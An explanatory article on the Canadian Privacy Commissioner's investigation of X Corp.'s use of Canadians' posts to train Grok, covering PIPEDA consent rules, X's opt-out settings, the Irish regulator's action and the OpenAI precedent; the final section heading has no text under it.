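# The Canadian Privacy Commissioner's investigation of X over AI training data

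## What is the Privacy Commissioner investigating, and how did the case begin?

In February 2025 Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, opened an investigation into X Corp., which runs the social media platform X (formerly Twitter). The investigation concerns whether the company broke federal privacy law by collecting, using and disclosing Canadians' personal information to train artificial intelligence models, including the chatbot Grok. No findings are known to have been published as of early December 2026. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Issue sheets on the Study of challenges posed by AI* (2026), a set of briefing notes for a parliamentary study, listed X beside OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 2 February 2026. This is the latest known official confirmation that the case was open.

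In June 2026, Dufresne published findings against X Corp. in a separate case about sexualized deepfakes, fake images of real people that users made with Grok. *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) addresses complaints that Dufresne himself started in January 2026, and it does not rule on AI training.

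The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) is an independent regulator that reports to Parliament. It oversees how federal institutions handle personal information under the Privacy Act, and how businesses handle it under the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA). The X case falls under PIPEDA, which defines personal information as information about an identifiable individual. Such information still counts as personal when it is public or inaccurate.

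The American AI company xAI released the chatbot Grok in November 2023. People can use it inside X by addressing the @Grok account in a public thread, or through a separate app and website. X Corp. told the OPC that it had about 8.8 million daily users in Canada as of April 2025, counting only those it can show advertising or sell subscriptions to. The platform presumably holds information about more Canadians than that, because people without accounts also appear in users' posts and photographs.

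A large language model, like the one behind Grok, produces text by predicting what comes next. Developers first pre-train it on an enormous collection of text, much of it copied from the web, gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, many of them written or selected by people, so that it behaves like an assistant. The OPC sees a privacy risk at both stages because a model can memorize pieces of its training data and repeat them to strangers. The risk is worst where people thought they were writing for a small audience, or where someone else posted the information about them.

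### Three days in February 2025

On 25 February 2025, Brian Masse, then the New Democratic Party (NDP) member of Parliament for Windsor West in Ontario, wrote to Dufresne. According to a release the NDP (2025) issued the same day, Masse asked him to investigate the effects of having X on government devices and whether this could put Canadians' personal information at risk. The party objected that X collects posts, likes, bookmarks and reposts without telling people what the information is for.

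Much of the release was about Elon Musk, who owns X. Masse said that Musk used the platform to campaign for favoured candidates, had supported Donald Trump's idea of making Canada the 51st American state, and held a lot of data on Canadians and their elected officials. Masse called this a matter of national security. In an interview for CTV News' *NDP's Masse calls for investigation into X over data privacy concerns* (2025), he pointed out that Parliament had removed TikTok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from its devices, and asked why X was still there.

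Dufresne replied on Wednesday 26 February. In the passage CTV News quoted, he confirmed that his office would investigate whether X complies with PIPEDA in its "collection, use, and disclosure of Canadians' personal information to train AI models". An investigator would contact Masse early the following week.

The Privacy Commissioner declined the part of the request about government devices because it was outside his jurisdiction. He named three bodies he considered responsible: the Board of Internal Economy, which runs the administration of the House of Commons; the Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments; and the Commissioner of Canada Elections, who enforces election law. Election law has little obvious connection to apps on phones, so he presumably included the last partly because of Masse's remarks on Musk's campaigning.

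The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) publicly announced the investigation on Thursday 27 February. Its brief announcement, *Privacy Commissioner investigation into complaint about social media platform X* (2025), repeats the scope from Dufresne's letter and mentions "a complaint", but does not name the complainant or Grok. According to Reuters' *Canada watchdog probing X's use of personal data in AI models' training*, the OPC gave no further details of the complaint, and X did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

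Masse's own party identified him as the complainant, announcing on the same Thursday that he had secured an investigation. Months later, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Consolidated issue sheets for a general information session (ETHI)* (2025), a set of briefing notes from October 2025 for the House of Commons ethics committee, confirmed that the complainant was "(now former) MP Brian Masse". Masse had lost Windsor West in the April 2025 general election. His defeat doesn't affect the complaint, because PIPEDA allows individuals to complain whether or not they hold public office.

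### Where the AI question came from

The OPC opened its investigation into X's use of data to train AI in response to Masse, who had asked about X on government phones. It is unclear whether his letter mentioned training, because neither he nor the OPC is known to have published it.

The evidence from before Dufresne's reply suggests that it did not, or not prominently. The NDP's summary of 25 February does not mention AI, and the only AI product Masse mentioned to CTV was DeepSeek, as an example of an app that Parliament had removed. AI training first appears in Dufresne's reply. The NDP (2025) referred only later, on 27 February, to concerns that X might use Canadians' data "to train artificial intelligence to influence their political decisions".

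Two later accounts, JURIST's news item *Canada privacy commissioner to investigate X's use of personal data* (2025) and the OPC's October 2025 briefing, attribute those words to the complaint itself. Although the OPC has the letter on file, whoever prepared the briefing probably worked from press coverage, because the text matches JURIST's almost word for word, including the next sentence about the NDP's reaction. The briefing therefore adds little evidence that the words come from the complaint.

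The only hint that Masse raised the AI issue is one phrase in a report for The Canadian Press. *Canadian privacy commissioner to investigate X's use of personal data* (Bronskill, 2025) described the device questions as "other issues raised by Masse", which could imply that he had raised the AI issue too. The word "other" is weak evidence, and on balance the focus on training more likely came from Dufresne than from Masse.

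If so, it is probably because Dufresne has no say over which apps members of Parliament install but does have authority over what a company does with personal information in the course of business, and Masse had complained that nobody knew what X did with that information. The OPC had also just dealt with the same practice at LinkedIn, which had begun training AI models on Canadian members' information, reportedly without prior notice, and paused on 1 November 2024 while it talked to the regulator. The OPC never opened a formal investigation into LinkedIn, but it opened one into X a day after Masse wrote.

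### What falls inside the investigation

In its statement of 27 February, the NDP raised the concerns that X may train AI on Canadians' data and that the AI may then sway how Canadians vote. Dufresne took up only the first. X Corp. could have broken PIPEDA even if its model has nothing to do with politics, and a finding that it complied would not make Masse's worry about influence unreasonable. Political influence would matter legally if there were evidence that X Corp. trained models for that purpose, because PIPEDA also restricts the purposes for which a company may use personal information.

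On 27 February, Masse also spoke of algorithms that someone could manipulate to spread misinformation. If he meant the system that decides which posts a user sees, that is different from training a language model, and Dufresne did not include it in the stated scope of the case.

Collecting, using and disclosing information are different acts. X Corp. collects information when it gathers what people post and do on the platform. It uses the information if it trains a model on it. It discloses the information if it passes it to somebody else, most likely xAI, which develops Grok and was still a separate company from X when Masse complained. The OPC told the ethics committee that the case concerns "the training of X's AI models, including Grok", a description that leaves out xAI's role.

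The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) has publicly named only X Corp. as a respondent in the training investigation. Dufresne opened a case against xAI in January 2026, but it concerns deepfakes. His announcement of that case, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada expands investigation into social media platform X* (2026), restated the original scope for X Corp. without adding xAI to it. The OPC may therefore have to address xAI's conduct in training indirectly, by examining what X Corp. handed over and on what terms.

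X Corp. is an American company, but that is unlikely to stop the case, because PIPEDA applies to foreign organizations that have a "real and substantial connection" to Canada. In the deepfake decision, the OPC found that X Corp. has such a connection because it has Canadian users, earns money from advertising and subscriptions, and moves personal information between the two countries. The same facts would apply to AI training.

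### How a PIPEDA case runs

Under section 11 of PIPEDA, an individual can file a written complaint, as Masse did, or the Commissioner can initiate one after concluding that there are reasonable grounds to investigate. Opening an investigation means that the OPC has accepted the complaint, not that it has ruled against the company. In fiscal year 2024–25, the OPC received 1,467 complaints under PIPEDA and accepted 446. Some of the rest fell outside its jurisdiction, and it often asks people to raise the matter with the company's privacy officer first.

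The OPC tries to settle complaints by negotiation and persuasion. If a company will not cooperate, the Commissioner can summon witnesses, put them under oath and compel them to produce evidence. All of this happens in private, and confidentiality obligations prevent the OPC from discussing open cases, so its later statements about X have added little to the first.

Section 13 of the Act gives the Commissioner one year from the filing of a complaint to prepare a report with findings and recommendations. For the complaint of 25 February 2025, that year ended in late February 2026. No report is known to exist. The OPC treats one year as a target for its in-depth investigations, to be met "whenever possible", and it often meets it. The 438 PIPEDA complaints it closed in 2024–25 took 8.8 months on average. The big technology cases take longer. The TikTok investigation took about 30 months, and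 the OpenAI investigation, which began in May 2023, was still open in February 2026. Dufresne ran both jointly with provincial regulators, which slows an investigation, and the OPC has not announced any such partner for the X training case. Even so, 21 months without findings is not unusual enough to indicate the likely outcome.

PIPEDA does not require the Commissioner to publish every report, but he may publish findings if he considers it in the public interest, as JURIST noted. It would be surprising if he kept this result private, because he announced the investigation himself and has since discussed it with Parliament.

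The OPC's main finding in a report is whether the complaint is well-founded, meaning that the company broke the law. If so, the OPC also states whether the company has fixed the problem (resolved), has committed to fixing it (conditionally resolved) or has done neither to the OPC's satisfaction (not resolved). The OPC found the deepfake complaints well-founded and not resolved.

More than half of the complaints the OPC closed in 2024–25 ended in early resolution, its term for a form of mediation. Dufresne can also end an investigation early by accepting a company's promises. In February 2025, the month the X case began, he announced an investigation into PowerSchool, a school software company, over a data breach affecting millions of Canadian students, parents and teachers. He closed it after the company agreed to security measures that July and put them in a public letter of commitment.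 X Corp. could in principle end the training case in the same way, by changing its practices before Dufresne reaches a conclusion.

If the case leads to findings, Dufresne can recommend changes, but he cannot order X Corp. to make them or fine it. He told members of Parliament in February 2026 that without order-making powers "we have to count on their collaboration" (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). In 2025, he and the British privacy regulator jointly investigated a breach at the genetic testing company 23andMe, and the British regulator fined the company while Dufresne could only issue recommendations.

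Only the Federal Court can order a company to correct its practices, and it can also award damages to the complainant. Under section 14, the complainant can apply for a hearing once the Commissioner has reported. Section 15 lets the Commissioner apply instead, but if an individual started the case, he needs that person's consent, so here he would need Masse's. The court hears the matter afresh rather than simply enforcing the report. Going to court is also expensive for a regulator with an annual budget of about $38 million. The OPC spent some $771,000 on outside lawyers in 2023–24, when it had two cases before the Federal Court and three before the Federal Court of Appeal.

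## What is known about how X uses posts to train Grok?

X says on its help page about Grok that it may share users' public posts with xAI to train the chatbot, and its privacy policy has allowed AI training since 2023. Much less is known about when X began using Canadians' posts, how many it has given xAI, and on what terms.

### From a post to a model

X says it may share "public X data" with xAI to train and fine-tune Grok and other generative AI models. This data includes public posts, metadata about posts such as engagement and reposts, public Spaces (live audio conversations), and public profile details such as a user's bio and display name.

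If she then asks Grok on X to improve her cover letter, X may share her request and Grok's answer for training too. The separate Grok app and website have their own rules, but xAI may also train on conversations there, according to its consumer FAQ (xAI, 2025). Both companies advise people not to tell Grok anything personal or sensitive.

X says it does not train on posts from private accounts, and its definition of public X data does not include direct messages. Its privacy policy is broader. ConductAtlas' *Machine Learning and AI Model Training Using Collected Data*, a record from a service that monitors companies' terms, quotes a sentence in it that lets X train models on "the information we collect and publicly available information". That sentence has no exception for private messages. X may well do less than its policy permits, but confirming that would require inspecting its systems.

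Suppose the woman has a brother who doesn't use X. If she names him in a public post, the post contains information about him, but he has no X setting to change. xAI could also pick up information about him elsewhere, because it pre-trained Grok mainly on publicly available material, including raw web pages. xAI says that it does not actively seek out personal information but that this material may "incidentally" include some, and it gives politicians and celebrities as examples. Even if xAI does not seek it out, a large collection of web pages and social media posts will inevitably contain a great deal of information about ordinary people.

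### Looking up posts is not training

Grok can also search public posts on X while answering a question. It uses the posts it finds for that one answer, and the search does not change the model's internal numbers. If the woman in Halifax deletes her post, a later search should no longer find it.

Deleting a post after xAI has trained on it does not undo the post's effect on the model. xAI points out that a trained model no longer accesses its pre-training data, but the model can still repeat passages it has memorized.

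If Grok quotes a post that a Canadian made earlier the same day, it has almost certainly looked the post up, so the quotation is not evidence that xAI trained on it.

### How the terms changed

X added the sentence about training to its privacy policy in 2023, a couple of months before xAI released Grok. According to TechRadar's *X confirms it will use public data to train AI models*, Alex Ivanovs of the website Stackdiary noticed it first. Fortune (2023) reported on 31 August that the new policy would also let the company collect users' employment and educational histories, partly to recommend jobs and show more relevant advertising.

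Most users probably learned about the training only in July 2024, when some found a new setting that X had switched on for everyone. ABC News' *One Tech Tip*, a consumer guide to chatbot settings, said X had "quietly activated" it. X later told the Swiss data protection commissioner that it had introduced the opt-out on 16 July, according to the commissioner's *Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter* (2025).

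X defended the setting by saying it gave users control. Its Safety account wrote on 26 July 2024 that all X users could decide whether their public posts trained Grok, and that they already had a separate control for their conversations with the chatbot. Engadget's *Here's how to stop Grok's AI models using your tweets for training* reproduced the post. If "all" was accurate, Canadians could already opt out on that date. Those who had not heard about the setting were still included by default.

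Morris (2024) reported in Fortune that, from 15 November 2024, a new X privacy policy would allow third-party "collaborators" to use X data to train their own models. The policy mentioned an opt-out but did not make clear how to use it. X also changed its terms of service. Tech.co's *Musk Sneaks in X AI Training Clause* quoted a licence that lets X use what people provide for "training of our machine learning and artificial intelligence models", and noted that X can sublicense the content. These were the last changes before Masse complained in February 2025.

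ConductAtlas' *License Includes AI and Machine Learning Training* (2026) shows that the licence was still in a copy of X's terms from 1 October 2026. X has since published a version dated 9 October, but as of mid-November ConductAtlas had not checked whether the new version contains the clause. X is unlikely to have dropped the clause in those few days.

X's help page gives no age limit for posts used to train Grok. Someone who joined Twitter in 2012 accepted terms written more than a decade before Grok existed and may have posts from every year since.

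### What opting out does

To opt out on X, a user opens "Privacy & Safety" in the settings, then "Data sharing and personalization", then "Grok & Third-party Collaborators", and unticks the box that allows training and fine-tuning. This box covers public posts and conversations with Grok on X. A second box on the same screen controls whether X shares data with xAI to personalize Grok's answers, and unticking the first does not stop that sharing.

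The opt-out has other gaps. X and xAI may still train on a conversation with Grok if the user rates one of its answers with a thumbs up or down. X also warns that Grok will keep learning from how people use features it powers, such as recommendations. The opt-out does not stop Grok from finding public posts in live searches, because it applies only to training. Making an account private keeps its posts out of both training and live searches, but the user then loses their public audience.

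The equivalent control in the Grok app and on its website is called "Improve the model". xAI says that people who use Grok without logging in have no such choice "in some regions (excluding the EU/UK)". It does not list those regions, but Canada could be one.

None of these settings removes information from a model that has already been trained. xAI promises only that a user's "new conversations" will stay out of training. The dependable way to remove the influence of posts from a trained model is to retrain it without them, which is very expensive for a model of Grok's size. X does not offer this on its help page. A Canadian who found the setting in late July 2024 could therefore keep posts out of later training, but could not undo any use xAI had already made of them.

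### Two companies under one owner

X Corp. has to pass posts to xAI before xAI can train on them, and that step may count as a disclosure. On its help page, X says it may "share with xAI" public data for training. ConductAtlas quotes less specific wording from xAI's privacy policy, last updated in May 2026: "Public X posts are provided by X". That could equally refer to live search or to training.

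When Masse complained, Elon Musk owned X and had founded xAI, but the two companies did not yet share a parent company. On 28 March 2025, a month after the investigation opened, their holding companies became subsidiaries of X.AI Holdings Corp. On 2 February 2026, Musk's rocket company SpaceX became the direct parent of X.AI Holdings. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada described these changes in its deepfake decision and noted that the corporate structures of X Corp. and xAI themselves had not changed.

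X Corp. and xAI are therefore still two companies, and the OPC assessed each one's compliance separately in the deepfake case. That weakens any argument that X Corp. is only moving data within one business. The argument was even weaker in February 2025, when the companies had no common parent. Because X Corp. is the only named respondent, the terms on which it gave posts to xAI are probably among the most important documents the OPC could request. Neither company is known to have published them.

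xAI told the OPC that it had about 1.3 million daily users in Canada as of February 2026, counted on the same commercial basis as X Corp.'s 8.8 million from April 2025. The two figures can't be added together, because many people presumably use both services. They also don't measure how many Canadians are in the training data, which could include people who left the platform years ago and people who never joined.

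### What the Irish regulator found out

The fullest public record of how X uses posts to train Grok comes from Ireland. X's European operations are based there, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads enforcement of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) against the company.

In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order against X, using a power it had never used before. X called the order "unwarranted" and said the regulator was singling it out. According to Euronews (2024), X said it had been proactive and transparent with regulators about Grok since 2023.

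On 8 August 2024, X agreed to suspend its use of personal data from European users' public posts that it had processed to train Grok between 7 May and 1 August, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). If X introduced the opt-out on 16 July, it had been training on Europeans' posts for ten weeks before they could refuse.

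The judge, Ms Justice Reynolds, said in remarks that the Data Protection Commission (2024) published that X seemed to have accepted that protective measures were necessary, but had introduced them only months after it started processing the data, and even then not for all users at once. She also said that data from that period was already going into Grok, although she was unsure which version.

On 4 September X made its undertaking permanent, and the court struck out the case without deciding whether the training was lawful. The undertaking appears narrower than a ban on training with European posts, since in March 2025 the Swiss data protection commissioner (FDPIC) still described use of posts as X's default and noted that X offered the same opt-out in the EU. After an informal preliminary investigation, the FDPIC accepted that opt-out as sufficient under Swiss law.

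On 11 April 2025, six weeks after Dufresne announced his investigation, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry into whether X's Irish company had lawfully processed Europeans' public posts to train Grok. The inquiry also covers transparency and the GDPR principle of purpose limitation, which restricts companies from using data for purposes incompatible with the one they collected it for.

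X answered several rounds of questions in 2025, but the Data Protection Commission (DPC) was still gathering information at the end of that year, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The DPC must consult other European regulators, which can object to its draft, before it can adopt a decision. No decision is known as of early December 2026. The DPC also has a separate inquiry, opened in February 2026, into sexualized images made with Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

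More recently, the DPC has turned its attention to AI agents, programs that can act on a person's behalf in other services. On 17 November 2026, EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, citing POLITICO, reported that X had paused training models on information gathered by its agent, Grok Bot. The DPC had objected that this information included material about other people. It is unclear whether the pause applies outside Europe.

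On 4 December the Data Protection Commission announced that several companies had dropped plans to train on private communications they would have obtained through agents or similar tools. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) does not name the companies, so it does not establish that X was one of them.

### What remains unknown about Canadians' data

The Irish undertaking protects users in the European Economic Area, and no equivalent for Canadians is known. X probably treated Canadians' posts much as it treated Europeans' posts, because its policies and its July 2024 announcement were not limited to Europe. But the 7 May start date applies to European posts, and X could have started earlier in Canada, where its privacy policy had allowed training since 2023.

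It is also unknown which versions of Grok were trained on Canadian posts, how many Canadians have opted out, and what X or xAI removes before training. xAI says it filters its data and takes steps to minimize personal and sensitive information, but gives no details that outsiders could check. X's help page has no list of measures comparable to those LinkedIn agreed to with the Irish regulator: using less data from a shorter period, filtering out some sensitive content, and doing more to keep under-18s' data out of training.

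Outside researchers have also been unable to establish how X uses posts to train Grok. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of a Stanford University project that scores AI developers on what they disclose, gave xAI zero for describing its public datasets and for explaining its web crawling. In both cases, the report noted that xAI had provided no information about how it acquires data. Stanford could only request records, but the OPC can compel their production, so its findings could be the first detailed account of what happened to Canadians' posts.

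## What does Canadian law require before personal information is used to train AI?

PIPEDA has no rules specific to AI training, so the OPC applies the Act's general rules. A company covered by the Act may handle personal information only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate. It also needs people's consent, unless an exception applies, and must be open about how it handles their information.

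The closest precedent for the X case is a joint investigation of OpenAI, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) and the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta concluded on 6 May 2026. *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (OPC, 2026) covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the joint investigation began in May 2023. According to OpenAI, more than 99% of the pre-training data came from the public web, and the rest from licensed sources such as news outlets. OpenAI then fine-tuned the models partly on users' chats.

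Dufresne could depart from this reasoning in the X case, but he seems to want other companies to follow it. In the *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, he said he expected the findings to inform the design of other AI technologies.

### Does PIPEDA reach X Corp. and xAI?

In June 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) found that both X Corp. and xAI have a "real and substantial connection" to Canada. It cited their Canadian users and revenue, and terms of service and privacy policies that apply to people in Canada. It relied on an earlier Federal Court case, *A.T. v. Globe24h.com*, for the principle that a company operating through a website can have such a connection without a physical presence in the country. The OPC also considered Canadians who have never joined X, because X Corp. can still collect information about them from the platform.

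OpenAI also argued that Canadian law could not cover anything it did before it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when it had no staff or office in Canada. The four regulators disagreed, because OpenAI had built the product partly from Canadians' information and still held the datasets. xAI would probably get the same answer if it argued that it had trained an early version of Grok before Canadians could use it. X Corp. can hardly make this argument, because Canadians were using its platform long before Grok existed.

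### The appropriate purposes test

Under subsection 5(3) of PIPEDA, the OPC looks at how sensitive the information is, whether the company has a legitimate need, and whether the practice meets that need. It then asks whether a less intrusive method would work as well at a comparable cost, and whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefits.

The regulators accepted that developing a chatbot is a legitimate purpose, but they objected to how much data OpenAI had collected. Its datasets contained trillions of words. OpenAI had removed pornography, duplicates and, for GPT-4, some sites that compile information about individuals, but it had left in social media and websites aimed at children. The regulators concluded that the data must have included medical details, political opinions and information about children. They called the collection overbroad and therefore inappropriate.

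OpenAI argued that models need informal writing to learn how people talk, and that it was not seeking information about particular people. The regulators largely accepted both points, but did not accept OpenAI's description of the personal information as "incidental".

OpenAI also said that no less intrusive method could produce a highly capable model. It cited a Google experiment with differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model can learn from any single record. Google's model performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The regulators answered that OpenAI had since built a filter that masks names, phone numbers and other identifiers before training. They concluded from this that a less intrusive method would have been available.

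That inference is questionable, because the fact that OpenAI built a tool later does not prove that it could have built one in time for GPT-3.5. The argument is stronger against a company training models now. xAI says it filters its data, and the OPC could reasonably ask whether its filter does as much as OpenAI's.

The regulators treated users' chats differently. OpenAI had separated them from users' accounts, removed some identifiers, used only a small portion for training and let account holders opt out. The regulators considered that use proportionate, so OpenAI passed the appropriate purposes test for this use, but it still did not meet the consent requirement.

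### Express or implied consent

Under the OPC's guidelines, a company must generally get express consent if the information is sensitive, if people would not reasonably expect the use, or if the use leaves a meaningful risk of significant harm. Under PIPEDA, consent is valid only if people can reasonably be expected to understand what they are agreeing to, including the consequences.

OpenAI relied on implied consent for the data it took from the web. It said it could not identify and notify everyone mentioned in so much unsorted text, that it had published notices about its practices, and that the benefits of AI favoured an opt-out. The regulators replied that PIPEDA applies to new and old technology alike, and that only legislators can change its requirements.

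Under the federal, British Columbia and Alberta laws, OpenAI could not rely on implied consent because the data included sensitive information and people could not have expected OpenAI to train on it. Some had posted years or decades before ChatGPT existed, while others appeared only in what somebody else had written. The regulators saw no obvious connection between a person posting something for friends and a company they had never dealt with using it to train a model.

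That last point applies less directly to X Corp., which has a relationship with the people who post on its platform. But OpenAI also had a relationship with ChatGPT's users, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) records that the federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators required express consent to use those users' chats as well. Sensitive details could get past the filter, and many users probably did not know that OpenAI's human trainers might read what they wrote.

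This is probably the most damaging part of the decision for X Corp., because OpenAI had terms of service and an opt-out, much as X does, and they were not enough. X Corp. can respond that people who post publicly expect strangers to read their posts, which is less true of people typing to a chatbot.

Quebec's regulator, applying the province's own statute, also found that OpenAI should have kept the setting that allows training on chats off by default, whereas X turned its training setting on for everyone.

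### "Publicly available" is narrower than it sounds

PIPEDA lets companies use some publicly available information without consent, but only from the types of sources listed in a regulation. These include telephone directories, public registries, court records, and publications such as books and newspapers if the person provided the information. Social media is not on the list, and in 2018 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) held that profiles a company had copied from Facebook did not qualify. In the OpenAI case, the OPC and its partners said the exception would generally not cover scraped web data.

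Litigation over Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that collected people's photographs from the web, could change the scope of the provincial exceptions. In 2025 the Alberta Court of King's Bench struck the words "including, but not limited to, a magazine, book or newspaper" from that province's rule on publications. It kept the condition that it be reasonable to assume the person provided the information. In 2026 British Columbia's Court of Appeal confirmed that the province's privacy regulator had jurisdiction over Clearview. As of May 2026, an appeal of the Alberta ruling was pending, and so was a request for the Supreme Court of Canada to hear the British Columbia case.

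Neither ruling changes the federal regulation. The four regulators expected the litigation to affect what counts as publicly available, but not to change the outcome for OpenAI, because its sources were too varied. The litigation could matter more to X Corp., which has a narrower set of data. If courts eventually treat a public post as a publication, and apply the same reading to PIPEDA, X Corp. might not need consent for what users write about themselves, though it would still need consent for what they write about other people.

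### Openness and the other OpenAI findings

OpenAI's privacy pages were easy to find and in plain language, but the federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators still found them inadequate. A reader would not necessarily learn that OpenAI could train on what others had said about them on a blog or social media. X's help page is more specific because it lists the kinds of public X data used for Grok, so X Corp. may do better on openness than on consent. However, X's privacy policy permits more than the help page describes, which is a weakness.

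The same three regulators found that OpenAI had never assessed the overall accuracy of ChatGPT's statements about individuals. All four found that OpenAI did not give people adequate means to see, correct or delete their information, and that it had released the models without a finished policy on how long to keep data. OpenAI said it could not remove a person's information from a trained model. It could block the person's details from ChatGPT's answers and filter them out of future training, but only after verifying that the details belonged to the person asking.

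Some of these issues may never come up in the X case, which Dufresne announced as an investigation of collection, use and disclosure for training. But deletion is closely related, because X's opt-out does not remove anything from a model xAI has already trained.

### Why the regulators split over OpenAI

OpenAI generally disagreed with the findings and maintained that it had complied with the laws in most respects, but it negotiated. By the end, it had retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, was using its new filter on both web data and chats, and had adopted formal retention schedules. It had also added a web search feature that lets people check ChatGPT's answers against sources.

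OpenAI promised further changes, with quarterly progress reports to the regulators until it had made them all:

- a Canadian blog post, published alongside the findings, explaining how it trains its models and warning people not to share sensitive information in chats
- within three months, a notice about training for people who use ChatGPT without signing in, shown before their first prompt, and a fuller explanation of its data sources
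- within six months, data exports that are easier to read, a report confirming that strong controls will keep future datasets out of model development once OpenAI has retired them, and a test of a new protection for public figures' relatives who are minors and not public figures themselves

On that basis, the OPC called the complaint well-founded and conditionally resolved. It reasoned that the filter would greatly reduce the personal information in training data, that the public now knew more about AI, and that OpenAI had stopped using the offending models. It also cited a "pragmatic and flexible" reading of PIPEDA. The OPC did not require OpenAI to get express consent from everyone on the web, and it seems to have accepted that implied consent could be enough once a company has removed most of the sensitive material and people have a fair idea of what is happening.

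The evidence that the filter worked came from OpenAI, which had refused to let the regulators examine its systems. OpenAI reported that, after some additional training on similar examples, the filter caught 98–99% of the personal information in a public test set, with a false positive rate of 3–6%. Across trillions of words, the 1–2% it missed could still be a great deal of personal information.

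The British Columbia and Alberta regulators welcomed the same measures but held that OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain" consent for scraped data. They said their statutes are more specific than PIPEDA and leave less room for interpretation. Filtering future data could not provide the consent those statutes require. Quebec's regulator considered the purpose issue conditionally resolved but the consent issue unresolved.

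The OPC has announced no provincial partner in the X training case, so it can apply its more flexible reading of the law alone. It could therefore find that X Corp. broke the law and still conditionally resolve the case, if the company offers changes like OpenAI's. British Columbia and Alberta could reach a harsher result if they investigated X themselves, and unlike the OPC, they can issue orders.

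### LinkedIn, the nearest case on the facts

OpenAI mostly trained on other companies' websites. LinkedIn, like X, wanted to train on what its own members had posted. It paused in November 2024 to talk to the OPC and resumed training on Canadian members' data in November 2025, this time with notice and an opt-out.

LinkedIn resumed AI training, which suggests that a platform can train on Canadians' posts by default without immediately provoking a formal investigation. This is weak evidence that such training is legal, because the OPC never formally investigated LinkedIn and so never ruled on whether its members had consented. The comparison also helps X Corp. only partly, because LinkedIn stopped training and gave notice before resuming, whereas X turned its setting on before most users knew about it.

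### A post about an illness

This example applies the precedents above and is not an OPC finding. Suppose a woman in Halifax posts publicly on X that she has multiple sclerosis. She has never changed the training setting, which is on by default, and xAI trains Grok on her post.

Health information is generally sensitive, so X Corp. would normally need express consent to train AI on a user's posts about her illness. Failing to untick a box that X ticked by default is not express consent. The exception for publicly available information probably doesn't apply, since it does not cover social media. X Corp. could argue that she chose to make her illness public. The OPC accepts that people who post publicly can expect less privacy, but not that they give up all of it.

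The result could change if xAI masked her name and username before training, the kind of protection the OPC accepted from OpenAI. The model would then learn from a sentence about multiple sclerosis that didn't name her. Other details in the post could still identify her, so xAI would have to mask those too.

Suppose instead that she posts about her brother's multiple sclerosis, and he has no account. He accepted no terms and may not know the post exists. The regulators told OpenAI that it could not assume people had agreed to what others posted about them, so X Corp. would have almost no basis for claiming his consent, express or implied. xAI would also have to mask more than his name, because "my brother" would be enough to identify him if his sister's name were left in place.

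### X's best arguments

X Corp. could argue that users consented by accepting its terms, which expressly allow AI training. The main obstacle is the Facebook case, which concerned an app called "thisisyourdigitallife". Only 272 Canadians installed the app, but it may have exposed the data of more than 600,000, according to CIPPIC (2026), a public-interest law clinic that intervened in the case. In September 2024 the Federal Court of Appeal held unanimously that Facebook had failed to obtain meaningful consent, as National Magazine's *A strong signal to social media giants* reported. Facebook's terms ran to about 4,500 words and its data policy to about 9,100, according to Mondaq's *Facebook Federal Court of Appeal clarifies requirements for consent under PIPEDA*. After that ruling, X Corp. cannot safely assume that users understand a long document because they accepted it.

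The Supreme Court of Canada may overturn the ruling. It heard the appeal on 19 March 2026 and reserved its decision, and the lower court had put its own order on hold, according to the Supreme Court's record of the case, *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada*. No judgment is known as of early December 2026. The appeal also concerns how closely a company must monitor third parties that receive its data, according to Bennett Jones' *Privacy Goes to the Top Court*. The court's answer could affect X Corp.'s duties to users after it passes their posts to xAI.

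The case also shows the OPC the risk of not compelling evidence. The Federal Court originally dismissed it for lack of evidence, noting that the Commissioner had not used his power to compel any from Facebook. If the X case reaches court, the OPC will be in a much stronger position with records of what X Corp. gave xAI.

X Corp. can also point out that the posts were public. In the Clearview case, the Alberta court said that people who post without privacy settings expect search engines to find what they post. OpenAI relied on that passage, but the regulators answered that search engines are familiar and lead people to existing pages, whereas ChatGPT was new and generated its own text. The court's reasoning would help X Corp. defend Grok's live searches more than its training.

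The argument that users consented by not opting out is weaker for training before July 2024, when they had no opt-out setting. Even after that, not opting out could count as consent only for people who knew about the setting. The regulators cited *Englander v. TELUS*, a 2004 Federal Court of Appeal ruling, for the principle that not knowing about an opt-out can invalidate consent.

The argument that people now know much more about AI is X Corp.'s most promising, because the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) accepted a version of it from OpenAI. According to the OPC's annual report, *Championing privacy in the age of AI* (2026), 57% of Canadians have tried AI tools, up from 25% in 2023, and 88% are concerned about their personal information being used to train AI. People who worry about this practice have presumably heard of it, so the 88% figure gives X Corp. some support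 on reasonable expectations. But it doesn't show that people agree to the practice, and awareness in 2026 cannot show what users expected when X first gave their posts to xAI.

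## What has happened since the investigation opened?

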